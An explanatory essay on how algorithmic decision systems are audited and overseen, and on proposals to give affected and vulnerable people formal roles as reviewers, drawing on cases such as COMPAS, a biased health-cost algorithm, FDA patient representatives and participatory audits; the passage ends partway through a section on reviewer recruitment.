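# Independent trained reviewers and vulnerable groups in the oversight of AI systems

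## What overseeing an algorithm means and who does it

Public agencies and companies use algorithms to help decide who gets a job interview, a welfare payment or a place in a medical programme. These algorithms range from short scoring rules to large machine-learning models, and the people affected seldom learn how the system reached its result. Overseeing an algorithm means examining it, or the decisions it feeds into, to find faults and hold someone accountable for them. Many people now propose giving this work to reviewers who are independent of the developer, trained for the task, and drawn partly from the groups the system can harm most.

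A reviewer of an AI system can be an auditor or a human overseer. An auditor systematically examines how a whole system behaves and judges it against stated standards or expectations. A human overseer checks individual outputs or recommendations and can override them. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will face a new charge after release, has had both. The judge who reads the score and chooses between release and jail is a human overseer. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica acted as auditors when they compared the scores of defendants from 2013 and 2014 with criminal records two years later. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) recounts their finding that Black defendants were almost twice as likely to be wrongly labelled "high risk". No judge could have seen this in a single file, because an error rate can only be calculated across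 many cases. But the judge may know things about the defendant that the score doesn't take into account.

An audit of the program alone also leaves out what people do with it. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, cite research in which judges followed the recommendations of risk-assessment tools inconsistently, which can bring back a bias that the audit had ruled out. They also describe how Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80 percent instead of the 99 percent it recommended for public safety work. But 80 percent was the default setting, and so a fair guess at what real users would choose.

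### What an audit consists of and who carries it out

Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (Scheffler, 2026) compares an AI audit to an audit of tax returns or business records, in which the auditor checks whether the records match reality. Definitions of an AI audit differ mainly in how much they demand of the auditor. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of a 2026 book on the subject, tells Scheffler that auditors systematically probe a system and measure its outputs without direct access to its internals. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that the assessor must be separate from the engineering team, examine a specific system and compare it with articulated expectations, with accountability as the stated or implied aim. A product team testing its own model does not meet the requirement for separation, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*,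 prefers to call its work "evaluation" or "assurance".

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages. Auditors first decide which harm to look for, and in whom. They then choose the standard the system has to meet, which can be as loose as a published set of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in US hiring, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate. Third, they measure the system against that standard, and fourth, they report the results to the company, a regulator or the public. An audit can take place before a system goes into use, during a trial, or years after its release.

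Those who oversee algorithms include the developer's own staff (if they are separate enough from the engineers), consultancies, law firms, regulators, academics, journalists and civil society groups. Birhane and colleagues classify auditors as internal if they have a contractual relationship with the company under examination, and as external if they don't. By that test, an outside firm that the company hires is an internal auditor, even where a law such as the EU's Digital Services Act calls it "independent". In the strict sense, a third-party auditor neither develops nor uses the system, and is not a contractor for anyone who does.

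External auditors choose their own targets but struggle to get data, and companies may retaliate against them. Hired auditors get access, but on the client's terms. Geiger and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a company that screens job candidates. HireVue kept its most disputed features, including facial analysis, out of an audit, and the auditor it hired reported no bias. Pymetrics, another screening company, funded an audit of its own product, helped set the scope and co-authored the result. That audit found no bias beyond the four-fifths threshold, but it did not examine combinations such as race and gender together. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) concludes that oversight needs a mix of auditors who do not answer to one another, with researchers and civil society as a vital part of it.

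### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A case from American medicine shows why the second of the four stages, naming the standard, matters so much. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems use to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs from one large academic hospital, data that outside auditors rarely get. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

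The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

To look for bias, the researchers tested calibration. Write R for the risk score and Y for some outcome that matters. The score is calibrated across the two groups if

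E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have, on average, the same outcome. With cost as Y, the algorithm roughly passes. At the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5 percent the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. With health as Y, it fails. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

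Both results hold because Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest likely reasons, including the barriers that poor patients face even with insurance, lower trust in the health system, and doctors treating Black patients differently. An algorithm that predicts cost well will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are, and more accurate cost predictions would not correct this.

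To estimate how much this affected who got help, the researchers simulated a correction. Starting at the 97th percentile, they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. These figures come from the simulation, not from a retrained model, though people often quote them as the effect of giving the algorithm a better target. The researchers also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent with the model that predicted cost and nearly double that, 26.7 percent, with the one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

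The hospital's doctors also acted as human overseers, because they decided which patients to enrol. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the score, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 percent. So the doctors corrected at most a small part of the bias, perhaps because a doctor looking at one patient's record cannot see how the score affects thousands of others.

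The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Changing the algorithm's target to a combination of health and cost then reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They worry that an audit which begins after an institution has fixed its objective may only certify that objective, and they want affected communities to have a say before deployment. Their worry seems right, since an auditor who had accepted cost as the standard would have rated the product highly. The case gives less support to their proposal for affected communities, because academics with unusually complete data spotted the problem, and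 nobody tested whether patients would have spotted it too.

A related difficulty arose with facial analysis. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that label faces as female or male. All three were less accurate on faces that were both darker and more feminine. Microsoft and IBM accepted the findings, and two years later a follow-up found no significant differences in the same products. This was a success by the standard of equal accuracy, but Geiger and colleagues also report that critics who object to police surveillance as such replied that a system that recognises everyone equally well can still be used mostly in minority neighbourhoods. Accuracy figures could not answer these critics because they were disputing the standard itself.

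### Affected people and how much say they get

If choosing a standard is partly a choice of values, there is a case for involving the people who live with the results. Affected people are those a system makes decisions about, or who bear its effects, whether or not they use it. A patient whom the hospital's algorithm ranked too low is an affected person, even if she has never heard of the algorithm. A vulnerable group is one that is more exposed to harm from a system, or less able to contest it, because of poverty, disability, age, migration status, discrimination or a similar factor.

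People affected by an algorithm can help examine it themselves. A lay auditor audits a system without being a professional in auditing or AI. After a viral post showed Twitter's image-cropping algorithm cutting out Black faces, the company held an open competition to find further faults. Geiger and colleagues report that participants found similar biases against images of elderly, disabled and heavy people and images with Arabic script. In a participatory audit, affected people help set the standards or examine the system. In a community-led audit, a community chooses the questions and directs the work, usually with technical partners.

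"Participation" can mean many things. In a classic attempt to define it, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation in American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes by how much power they gave citizens. She classed the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as nonparticipation because their purpose is to "educate" or "cure" the people taking part. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are forms of tokenism, in which people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of citizen power. Partnership lets citizens negotiate, while at the two highest levels they hold most of the decision-making seats or run the programme outright.

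Consultation is the rung of Arnstein's ladder that matters most for AI, because it is the easiest to offer. Arnstein objected that it doesn't assure people that anyone will act on what they say. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials called 300 residents to a meeting about a funding proposal already drawn up without them, asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, and presented this as participation in planning. Consulting people for appearance while giving them no influence over the outcome is now also called participation-washing.

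Yet consultation worked in one of her own examples. Planners in Denver had concluded that poor residents, who were paying high prices in local shops, needed consumer education. The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to drop the classes and set up credit institutions. The planners had identified a real hardship but drawn the wrong objective from it, a mistake much like the one in the hospital's algorithm, and the people affected corrected it.

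Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The second point makes it hard for a few people to speak for a vulnerable group.

### From community testing to a specialist trade

Letting affected people run the tests would revive an old practice. *Making It Count* (Cherry and Bendick, 2018) traces audit studies back to the 1940s, though histories often date them to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. During the 1940s, hundreds of civic and religious groups in the United States were trying to improve race relations. Discrimination was mostly legal, so they had to rely on persuasion, and they needed facts to persuade people. At Fisk University, the sociologist Charles Johnson and his colleagues developed the community self-survey, in which residents gathered data on race relations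 in their own town and the university analysed them. Researchers at the American Jewish Congress went further and wanted citizens in charge of every phase.

Two people from that circle, the researcher Claire Selltiz and the housing activist Margot Haas Wormser, published a manual for such surveys in 1951. One of its methods was the "test case", in which two people who differ in race but otherwise match ask for the same thing, and the survey team compares how each is treated. This is the basic design of an audit study. A citizens' committee had used it on 62 Manhattan restaurants in June 1950, in a study that Selltiz designed and for which she trained the testers. No restaurant refused testers of colour, but some gave them worse tables and service. The committee took the results to restaurant owners and unions, asked them to pledge equal treatment, and distributed 10,000 pamphlets. A second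 round in 1952 found much less discrimination, but New York State had just tightened its enforcement, so the committee could not be sure that its own work had caused the change.

Community control did not always lead to more rigorous testing. In a New Jersey town that the researchers called "Northtown", the local committee accepted random sampling and interviews but rejected the test cases, partly because members disagreed about how much to embarrass local employers.

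Testing grew as a way to enforce the new civil rights laws. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas, still with community groups as partners. Universities, meanwhile, rewarded statistical rigour much more than slow local partnerships. Researchers moved towards correspondence studies, in which they send out fictitious applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Vecchione and colleagues describe a well-known study in which a few researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements.

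The new method let researchers run larger and more controlled studies, but it limited what they could learn. Of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, though substantial further discrimination occurs after the first callback. Many researchers also now send the two applications to different employers, which lets them measure discrimination across a market but not identify any employer who discriminated. Cherry and Bendick note that such a result is often of little use to community groups, who usually want somebody to change their behaviour.

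The older style did not disappear entirely. In 2006 and 2007 an organisation of New York restaurant workers recruited 37 volunteers, mostly from its own members, trained them in interviewing and sent them in pairs to apply for jobs waiting tables at expensive Manhattan restaurants. Testers of colour were 55 percent as likely as their white partners to get an offer.

Algorithm auditing took more from the specialist branch. Its early papers cite the housing and employment studies as their model. One of its standard tools, the "sock puppet", is a program that poses as a user, much like an automated correspondence study. Birhane and colleagues counted 341 academic audit studies in computing and related venues between 2018 and 2022, alongside the work of consultancies and law firms that audit for clients.

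## Proposals to give affected people a formal role

An audit of an AI system can go ahead without the people the system affects, and whether they take part usually depends on who runs the audit. Several authors propose a more formal role for affected people, or for reviewers in general. Their proposals differ in who would hold the role, who would appoint them, what they would see and what they could decide.

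### Representatives for decision subjects

In a 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems*, Anna Lenhart proposes that US federal agencies recruit and train decision subjects to work with the officials who buy, or set rules for, "consequential AI decision systems". She uses this term for software whose results serve as a basis for decisions in areas such as education, employment, financial services and the law. A decision subject is a person to whom a decision applies, such as someone seeking a job or a housing voucher.

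Part of Lenhart's argument is mathematical. Developers often try to deal with discrimination by calculating fairness metrics, but a system generally can't satisfy all of the many metrics at once. Suppose a program flags people as likely to reoffend, in two groups of 1,000. In group A 500 people will reoffend, and in group B 200 will. In both groups the program catches 80 percent of the future reoffenders, and 80 percent of the people it flags reoffend. It therefore flags 500 people in group A, 100 of them wrongly, and 200 people in group B, 40 of them wrongly. The groups are equal on those two measures, but the program wrongly flags 20 percent of the people in group A who won't reoffend (100 of 500), against 5 percent in group B (40 of 800). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program flags some people wrongly, equalising the rate of false flags will make the groups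 unequal on at least one of the other two measures. Somebody has to choose which measure matters, and Lenhart wants decision subjects to help choose.

Lenhart would start with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. The Biden and Trump administrations both issued guidance telling the GSA to identify the risks of high-impact AI systems, test them before awarding a contract and monitor how they perform afterwards. Representatives would advise on all three tasks as special government employees, a status that lets outsiders advise an agency from within, under federal ethics rules. Lenhart hopes this will also influence the private market, because companies that sell to both government and industry may keep the same practices for both.

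Another pilot would take place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has begun preparing early proposals for AI standards, called Zero Drafts, with help from outside stakeholders. NIST's first two topics, testing and transparency documents, apply to AI of every kind. Lenhart thinks these topics suit decision subjects less well, because such people can best judge a system in the setting where it is used. She would have decision subjects attend meetings and edit the draft text once NIST takes up topics such as hiring or criminal justice. The standards are voluntary, but regulators in many countries can refer to them in their rules.

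Lenhart also drafts a clause that Congress could add to new laws, such as the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act. Under this clause, an agency "shall develop and implement strategies to solicit the views of decision subjects". The agency would have to encourage them to take part in meetings with developers and assessors, and look for people with little or no financial interest in the companies concerned.

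Community groups would suggest candidates. For hiring software, an agency might work with job centres and libraries to find workers who have applied for jobs through it or who belong to communities that employers have historically discriminated against. For education software, it might recruit students, parents and teachers from poorer school districts. Training would cover the agency's procedures and how to avoid feeling intimidated by academics and industry experts.

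But the representatives would only advise. Lenhart's clause requires an agency to seek their views, but not to follow them or explain why it rejected them. This counts as consultation or placation on Arnstein's ladder. Lenhart recognizes the risk of participation-washing and asks that every pilot include an evaluation of the representatives' effect on final decisions.

### The model from drug regulation

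Lenhart bases her design on the Patient Representative Program of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The program grew out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients demanded that officials take their experience into account. According to the FDA's timeline, the agency set up an AIDS office in 1988 and expanded the office's scope to cancer and other serious diseases in 1993. That year, a patient representative first served on an advisory committee, a panel of outsiders that reviews the evidence on a product and advises the agency. Patient representatives first received voting rights in 1996 and began advising the agency's scientific reviewers directly in 2001. A 2012 law required the FDA to look for ways to involve patients in its regulatory discussions, and Lenhart based her clause on that law.

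The FDA recruits patient representatives when it needs someone with experience of a particular disease, such as haemophilia or ovarian cancer. Candidates must be adult US citizens who have had the disease or been the main caregiver for someone who has. They must also know most of the treatment options and research, be willing to speak in public and able to represent other patients' concerns objectively. The agency typically appoints them as special government employees and checks them for conflicts of interest, such as shares in a company that its decisions may affect, before they do any work. They receive training and access to confidential information, then sit on advisory committees or consult with the staff reviewing a product. Lenhart puts their number at a few hundred.

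An advisory committee cannot approve a drug, but the FDA's decisions usually match its recommendations. Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) cites an analysis of meetings from 2010 to 2021 in which the two matched in 262 of 298 cases, or 88 percent. The agency and the committee study much the same evidence, so they would often agree even if the committee had no influence. The figure also describes whole committees, so we can't infer much from it about what a committee's patient member contributed.

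Some patient representatives on FDA advisory committees cannot vote, and some committees have no patient representative at all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*, which drew on interviews with 30 current and former committee members in 2024. A right to vote also gives representatives little influence if the FDA stops asking for votes, and the committees meet less often than they did. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*, from RAPS, reports 50 meetings on human drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. According to the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said in 2023 that the committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes" and that full-time civil servants should decide on approval.

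Patients who aren't representatives can speak at the public part of a committee meeting, and they are selected much less strictly. Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* describes a study of 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Patients and their families gave almost half of the 1,481 testimonies, and 82 percent of all speakers favoured approval. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* reports that 43 percent disclosed a conflict of interest. Patient representatives are screened to keep out such conflicts.

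The FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after strong public testimony and despite weak data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an advocacy organisation brought hundreds of patients, caregivers and supporters to the committee meeting. The committee voted 7 to 3 against approval because it found too little evidence of benefit, but the head of the FDA's drug centre disagreed. Many observers attributed the approval to the patients' campaign. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official who challenged the decision, said that listening to patients meant learning "what matters to them", and that their testimony could not replace data.

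Unger's distinction is useful beyond drugs. A patient is an authority on which symptoms make life hard, but she cannot tell from her own recovery whether the drug caused it. Similarly, a rejected job applicant can explain which mistakes in a screening system do the most damage, but she cannot tell from her own rejection whether the system discriminates.

### Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

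The comparison holds best for the choice of what to measure. FDA patient representatives can advise on whether a trial should track an outcome that patients care about or a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as blood pressure that stands in for that outcome. Lenhart compares this to choosing metrics and benchmarks for an AI system. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined had, in effect, a bad surrogate endpoint, because it used cost to stand in for health. Lenhart also compares drug labels to the disclosures that come with an AI system. In both fields, a company brings a technical product to officials and knows far more about it than the people it will affect.

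The biggest difference is that a drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell a drug. It must submit trial data to get it, so the patient representative has a file to read and a decision to influence. As Lenhart acknowledges, most AI systems can enter the US market without meeting any testing or transparency requirement. Her focus on government purchasing therefore makes sense, because an agency can withhold a contract. But it doesn't help a person rejected by a private employer's software.

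People with a disease also usually know they have it, and many belong to patient groups and online forums. Lenhart relies on such networks to answer the objection that a few individuals can't represent a community. People rejected by a hiring program may not know that a program was involved, and they have no obvious reason to find one another. Their interests can also conflict. Two patients with the same cancer both gain from a drug that works, while two applicants for the same job or housing voucher are rivals. A representative who argues for a different standard is therefore arguing for some decision subjects to do better at the expense of others.

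A hospital is an easier place to start, because it knows who its patients are and controls which tools it uses. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) describes a panel at Stanford Health Care, for which researchers recruited 14 patients. The members receive training in the basics of AI and meet in monthly focus groups to discuss simple explanations of a tool and the values at stake. Ethicists analyse the transcripts, add the views of clinicians and developers, and write recommendations for the health system's leaders, who make the decisions. After a year, Michelle Mello, a professor at the school, wrote that the patients gave useful advice without slowing the assessments down, and that those with long experience of the hospital could point out problems in the workflows around a tool. Her assessment is encouraging but not independent,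 because she helped to create the panel.

*Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* recommends paying people from historically marginalised populations to serve on community advisory boards with decision-making authority.

### Participation as a legal duty

Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, also wants affected people to have real power, and argues that the law should guarantee it. *Democratizing AI* (Gilman, 2023), her brief for the research institute Data & Society, draws on decades of experience with anti-poverty programmes and environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, for example, requires US agencies to study the likely environmental effects of a major project before approving it, and to involve the public in the study.

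Gilman sets out eight principles. Participation should begin before officials decide to adopt a system, because they rarely change their minds afterwards, and it should continue after launch. It should be fair and accessible, with meetings at hours that working people can attend, childcare, transport, interpreters, and active efforts to find people who would not otherwise come. Communities should get training and technical support, and organisers should treat them as experts on their own lives. The institution has to budget for the work and commit to acting on the results.

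She also wants organisers to say clearly which decisions the public can influence, and to let the public help set the goals. Organisers should choose methods that suit the purpose, from opinion surveys to citizens' juries, in which a small group hears from experts over several days and then votes on recommendations. They should measure whether the process worked, using criteria that participants helped define. Her last principle is that legislation should make all this compulsory and enforceable.

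In this design, who takes part and how would depend on the system and the stage of its development, and there would be no standing representatives. Gilman acknowledges that small, intensive groups tend to have more influence on the outcome but exclude more people. She suggests combining several methods and making representatives answerable to a wider constituency.

Two of Gilman's examples show why the legal details matter. Home care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have to record their hours and location in a mobile app. One caretaker looking after her disabled sister was paid late because she could not get into the system for several weeks. Federal law required states to seek "stakeholder input" when they introduced such apps, but did not define the term, and Gilman reports that labour and disability advocates had no part in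 the decisions. In Brooklyn in 2019, a landlord planned to replace tenants' keys with facial recognition, but dropped the plan after the tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint. Gilman argues that asking the tenants first could have avoided the dispute. That may be true, but they stopped the system without any formal role, and a purely advisory role would not have given them the power to refuse it.

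Experience with public participation in environmental decisions gives Gilman's proposal moderate support. She cites a 2008 review for the US National Academies, which found that participation was, on average, associated with better and more legitimate decisions. This association may partly exist because competent agencies both consult more and decide better. Gilman says that good results depend on the quality of the process, and that bad processes can backfire.

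### Designing for reviewers who may fail

A formal role is useful only if the people in it do the job well. Johann Laux, a legal scholar who wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, suggests designing oversight on the assumption that they may do it badly. The draft required that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, but gave little detail on how. Laux borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can trust a government more readily when elections, courts and the separation of powers limit the damage it can do.

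Laux distinguishes reviewers who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as human overseers, from those who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeals boards. Either group may lack competence, deferring too readily to the machine (automation bias) or ignoring it when it is right. Either may also have poor incentives, because reviewers are bored or rushed, or because an auditor hopes for more work from the same client.

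Laux proposes six principles to counter these dangers. An institution should justify its oversight arrangements, ideally with experiments showing that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Auditors should serve for limited periods so that they do not become dependent on the companies they examine. Groups should make decisions where possible. The draft Act required two people to confirm the results of remote biometric identification. Laux points out that this may guard against bad motives, but that improving accuracy by pooling judgements takes at least three people. No single oversight body should hold too much power. People should be able to complain, appeal and in some cases sue when oversight fails. Institutions should publish how their oversight works and how well it performs, including whether the human involvement is real.

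The principles can conflict. Rotation removes auditors just as they are becoming good at the work, and groups can amplify their members' errors as well as cancel them out. Laux is more confident that his design would curb bad incentives than that it would improve competence. The Act as adopted falls well short of his demand for evidence. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it.

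Laux's design reserves no positions for affected people. Their main role in it is to make complaints, though he notes that groups with varied life experience can outperform experts under favourable conditions. His principles are still useful for assessing the other proposals. To meet them, Lenhart's programme would need several representatives for each system rather than one, with limited terms and published evidence of how they perform. Limited terms would be expensive, however, because the agency would have to keep training new people.

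### Three reasons for including affected people

Supporters of these proposals give three reasons for including affected people: they have a right to a say, their involvement makes decisions more legitimate, and they know things that experts don't. Supporters often treat these as one reason, but it helps to separate them because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

Gilman calls public participation a democratic right, and adds that people need not know how to build an algorithm to have an opinion on how it should affect their lives. *Black box no more*, a review of governance frameworks for AI in medical imaging, likewise describes participation in decisions that affect one's life as a core human right. No finding about accuracy could refute this claim, just as evidence that voters make mistakes does not refute the right to vote. A critic would have to argue that people can exercise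 the right in other ways, such as by electing the officials in charge or challenging decisions made about them. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) points out that the US constitution often requires government to let people challenge such decisions, and that these challenges can also expose systemic errors. But a successful appeal corrects one decision and may leave the standard behind it unchanged. An objection that is harder to answer is that a panel of 14 patients gives a say only to those 14, while the right would belong to everyone affected. The right also fits badly with the FDA's requirement that representatives know most of the relevant research, since rights do not usually depend on such knowledge.

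The claim about legitimacy is that people who did not take part in a decision will accept it more readily if someone like them did. Surveys could undercut this claim by showing that a panel does not affect the wider public's trust. Higher trust alone would not justify the panel, however. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was involved, but that trust is misplaced if the human can't do the job. Participation can also reduce trust. Gilman describes public hearings where citizens feel "talked at" and officials use the event to approve what they already wanted. The FDA's decision on eteplirsen pleased many patients but drew strong criticism inside the agency.

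The claim about knowledge is the easiest to test. It would be weakened if affected people found the same faults as other reviewers with equal time, training and information, or if their suggestions did not improve the system. It would also matter less to the case for a formal role if a survey could collect what they know. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* offers suggestive but incomplete evidence. Researchers had shortened a questionnaire that assesses how vulnerable homeless people are to nine items. Community members objected that it left out substance use or mental health, or lacked key indicators for them, and the researchers went back to work on the model. The gap they identified was plausible, but a short questionnaire can predict well even when it seems to omit something important, so their objection needs to be tested against what later happened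 to people.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports a study in which community members helped write the criteria for judging AI-generated images of objects from their culture. They contributed knowledge that is hard to capture with reference images or automated methods, especially for objects on which models have little data. They also said how they wished to be shown when several depictions might be technically accurate. An expert could in principle correct a factual error in such an image, but has no special authority over how the community wishes to be shown.

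The reason for including people also affects whom to include. *Who should I involve in my research and why*, a guide to medical research, explains that patients and carers cannot stand in for the general public, whose role is to consider the common good and how public money is spent. Researchers who want advice on what a disease is like need people who have lived with it. An agency that wants to know how hiring software fails disabled applicants should therefore consult disabled applicants, while one that wants public consent to the software may need a broad sample of citizens.

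### Participation and the quality of research

Matias and Price (2025) make the most ambitious version of the argument from knowledge in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*. They argue that involving affected communities can make evaluations of AI more valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure, and more reliable. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that uses statistics to investigate human rights violations. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), Price recalls that many scientists thought involving affected communities was ethically right but feared it would make the science worse.

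HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) summarises five parts of an evaluation that the group thinks participation improves. One is equipoise, by which the group means that people who disagree or are unsure commit to a shared process and agree to accept its result. Another is measurement. For example, patients and health workers might notice that medical bills are falling because people have stopped going to the doctor. The public can also help explain how a system arrives at its outputs, correct the inferences researchers draw from biased data, and interpret the findings.

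Their best example of measurement comes from Chicago. For a long time the city's police department published only its own summaries of complaints against officers. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to release the full texts, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation. The institute organised hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise complaints. Its data director, Trina Reynolds-Tyler, and HRDAG's Tarak Shah then used the volunteers' labels to train a machine-learning model to sort the larger collection. They found that the department had often played down the severity of complaints. For example, some that the volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape appeared in the police summaries as something more routine, such as an improper search. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that the police had not responded to missing persons reports, which led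 to a separate investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

This is good evidence that careful outside readers can correct an official measure. It is weaker evidence that affected people have special knowledge, because the volunteers were compared with a police department that had an interest in mild labels. Paid readers from another city might have caught the same cases. The volunteers also used AI to study police conduct, which is a different task from evaluating an AI system.

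The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is an algorithm that child welfare officials in Pennsylvania use to estimate risk to children. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) and the American Civil Liberties Union re-examined it and found that it unfairly placed certain families in the "high risk" category. HRDAG credits public involvement with helping to correct the bias in earlier evaluations. But professional statisticians and an established civil rights group led the work, so the case is at least as much evidence for independent review as for the value of lived experience.

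Matias and Price address scientists' objections that findings from one community may not apply elsewhere, that participants' judgements are subjective, that their data may be unreliable, and that the process costs too much. In response, they give examples from fields in which the public has long taken part in research. They also recognise that when researchers ask the public only to contribute data, people may not have properly consented to its use and may be doing unpaid work for someone else's benefit. Many of the article's cases come from projects that Matias, Price or their organisations worked on. The cases show that participation can improve an evaluation, but because they are successes, an agency cannot use them to estimate how often it will.

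## Choosing reviewers and the effect of their background

Recruiting affected people as reviewers involves finding them and persuading them to take part, and every recruitment method misses some people. How useful this is depends partly on whether a reviewer's background changes what he or she flags. Several experiments have tested this, mostly by asking people to rate offensive text or images.

### Four ways to recruit

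Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied recruitment in 37 AI projects that involved outsiders, and interviewed five researchers who had run such projects. Projects most often recruited through an organisation, such as a charity or advocacy group. Lenhart's plan for community groups to suggest candidates takes a similar approach. This helps when people distrust the institution recruiting them, because an organisation they trust can vouch for the project. But it leaves out people with no ties to an organisation, and organisations are likely to nominate their most confident and available members.

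It also leaves out organisations that the recruiter doesn't know. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. Approaching strangers had mixed success, and one interviewee said a colleague had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without gaining a collaboration. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports similar accounts from 18 people who run participatory machine-learning projects. The organisers usually prioritised a system's intended users, such as the medical professionals who would work with a diagnostic tool, and found it harder to engage people the system affects indirectly, such as patients.

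An open call can reach people who belong to no organisation, but it misses those who don't follow the channel where it appears, can't spare the time or don't know that an algorithm has judged them. Recruiting from a narrow setting leaves out even more people. *Queering the Audits* (2026), an audit of AI harms to queer communities, recruited its 16 workshop participants from a single conference. They had technical backgrounds in AI or AI policy, so the workshop can't show whether queer people without such training would find comparable harms.

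In a lottery, organisers draw names at random from a list, such as an electoral roll or a benefit agency's register of claimants. Invitations don't depend on the organisers' contacts or on people's eagerness to volunteer, though people can still decline. A lottery leaves out anyone who isn't on the list, which may include migrants and people without a fixed address. It can also miss small groups by chance. If a group makes up 2 percent of the list, a random panel of 20 has a 67 percent chance of including none of its members (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Organisers can avoid this by drawing separately from each group, but only if the list records who belongs to which. Kim, Balloli and colleagues sorted recruitment in their 37 projects into organisations, personal networks, media and advertising, and events, with no category for lotteries.

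Paid online panels are quick to recruit from and easy to balance. Companies such as Prolific keep a pool of people who take part in studies for money, and researchers can filter it by age, ethnicity and other traits. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, used Prolific to build DIVE, a large collection of judgements on AI-generated images. They accepted only fluent English speakers in the US or UK who had at least a technical or community college education, a good record on earlier tasks and a willingness to see harmful content. These filters are a sensible way to get careful work from people who know what they are agreeing to, but they also exclude people with little schooling or little English, and probably many of those whom such images would upset most.

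### Identity, experience and local knowledge

"Background" can mean several things, and recruiters may ask for one while hoping to get another. Demographic identity, such as being a Black woman of 25, is the easiest to filter for, but it doesn't show whether someone has direct experience of a system. A woman who has applied for jobs through a video-screening program may know that it cut her off mid-answer, while another woman of the same age and ethnicity may never have seen it.

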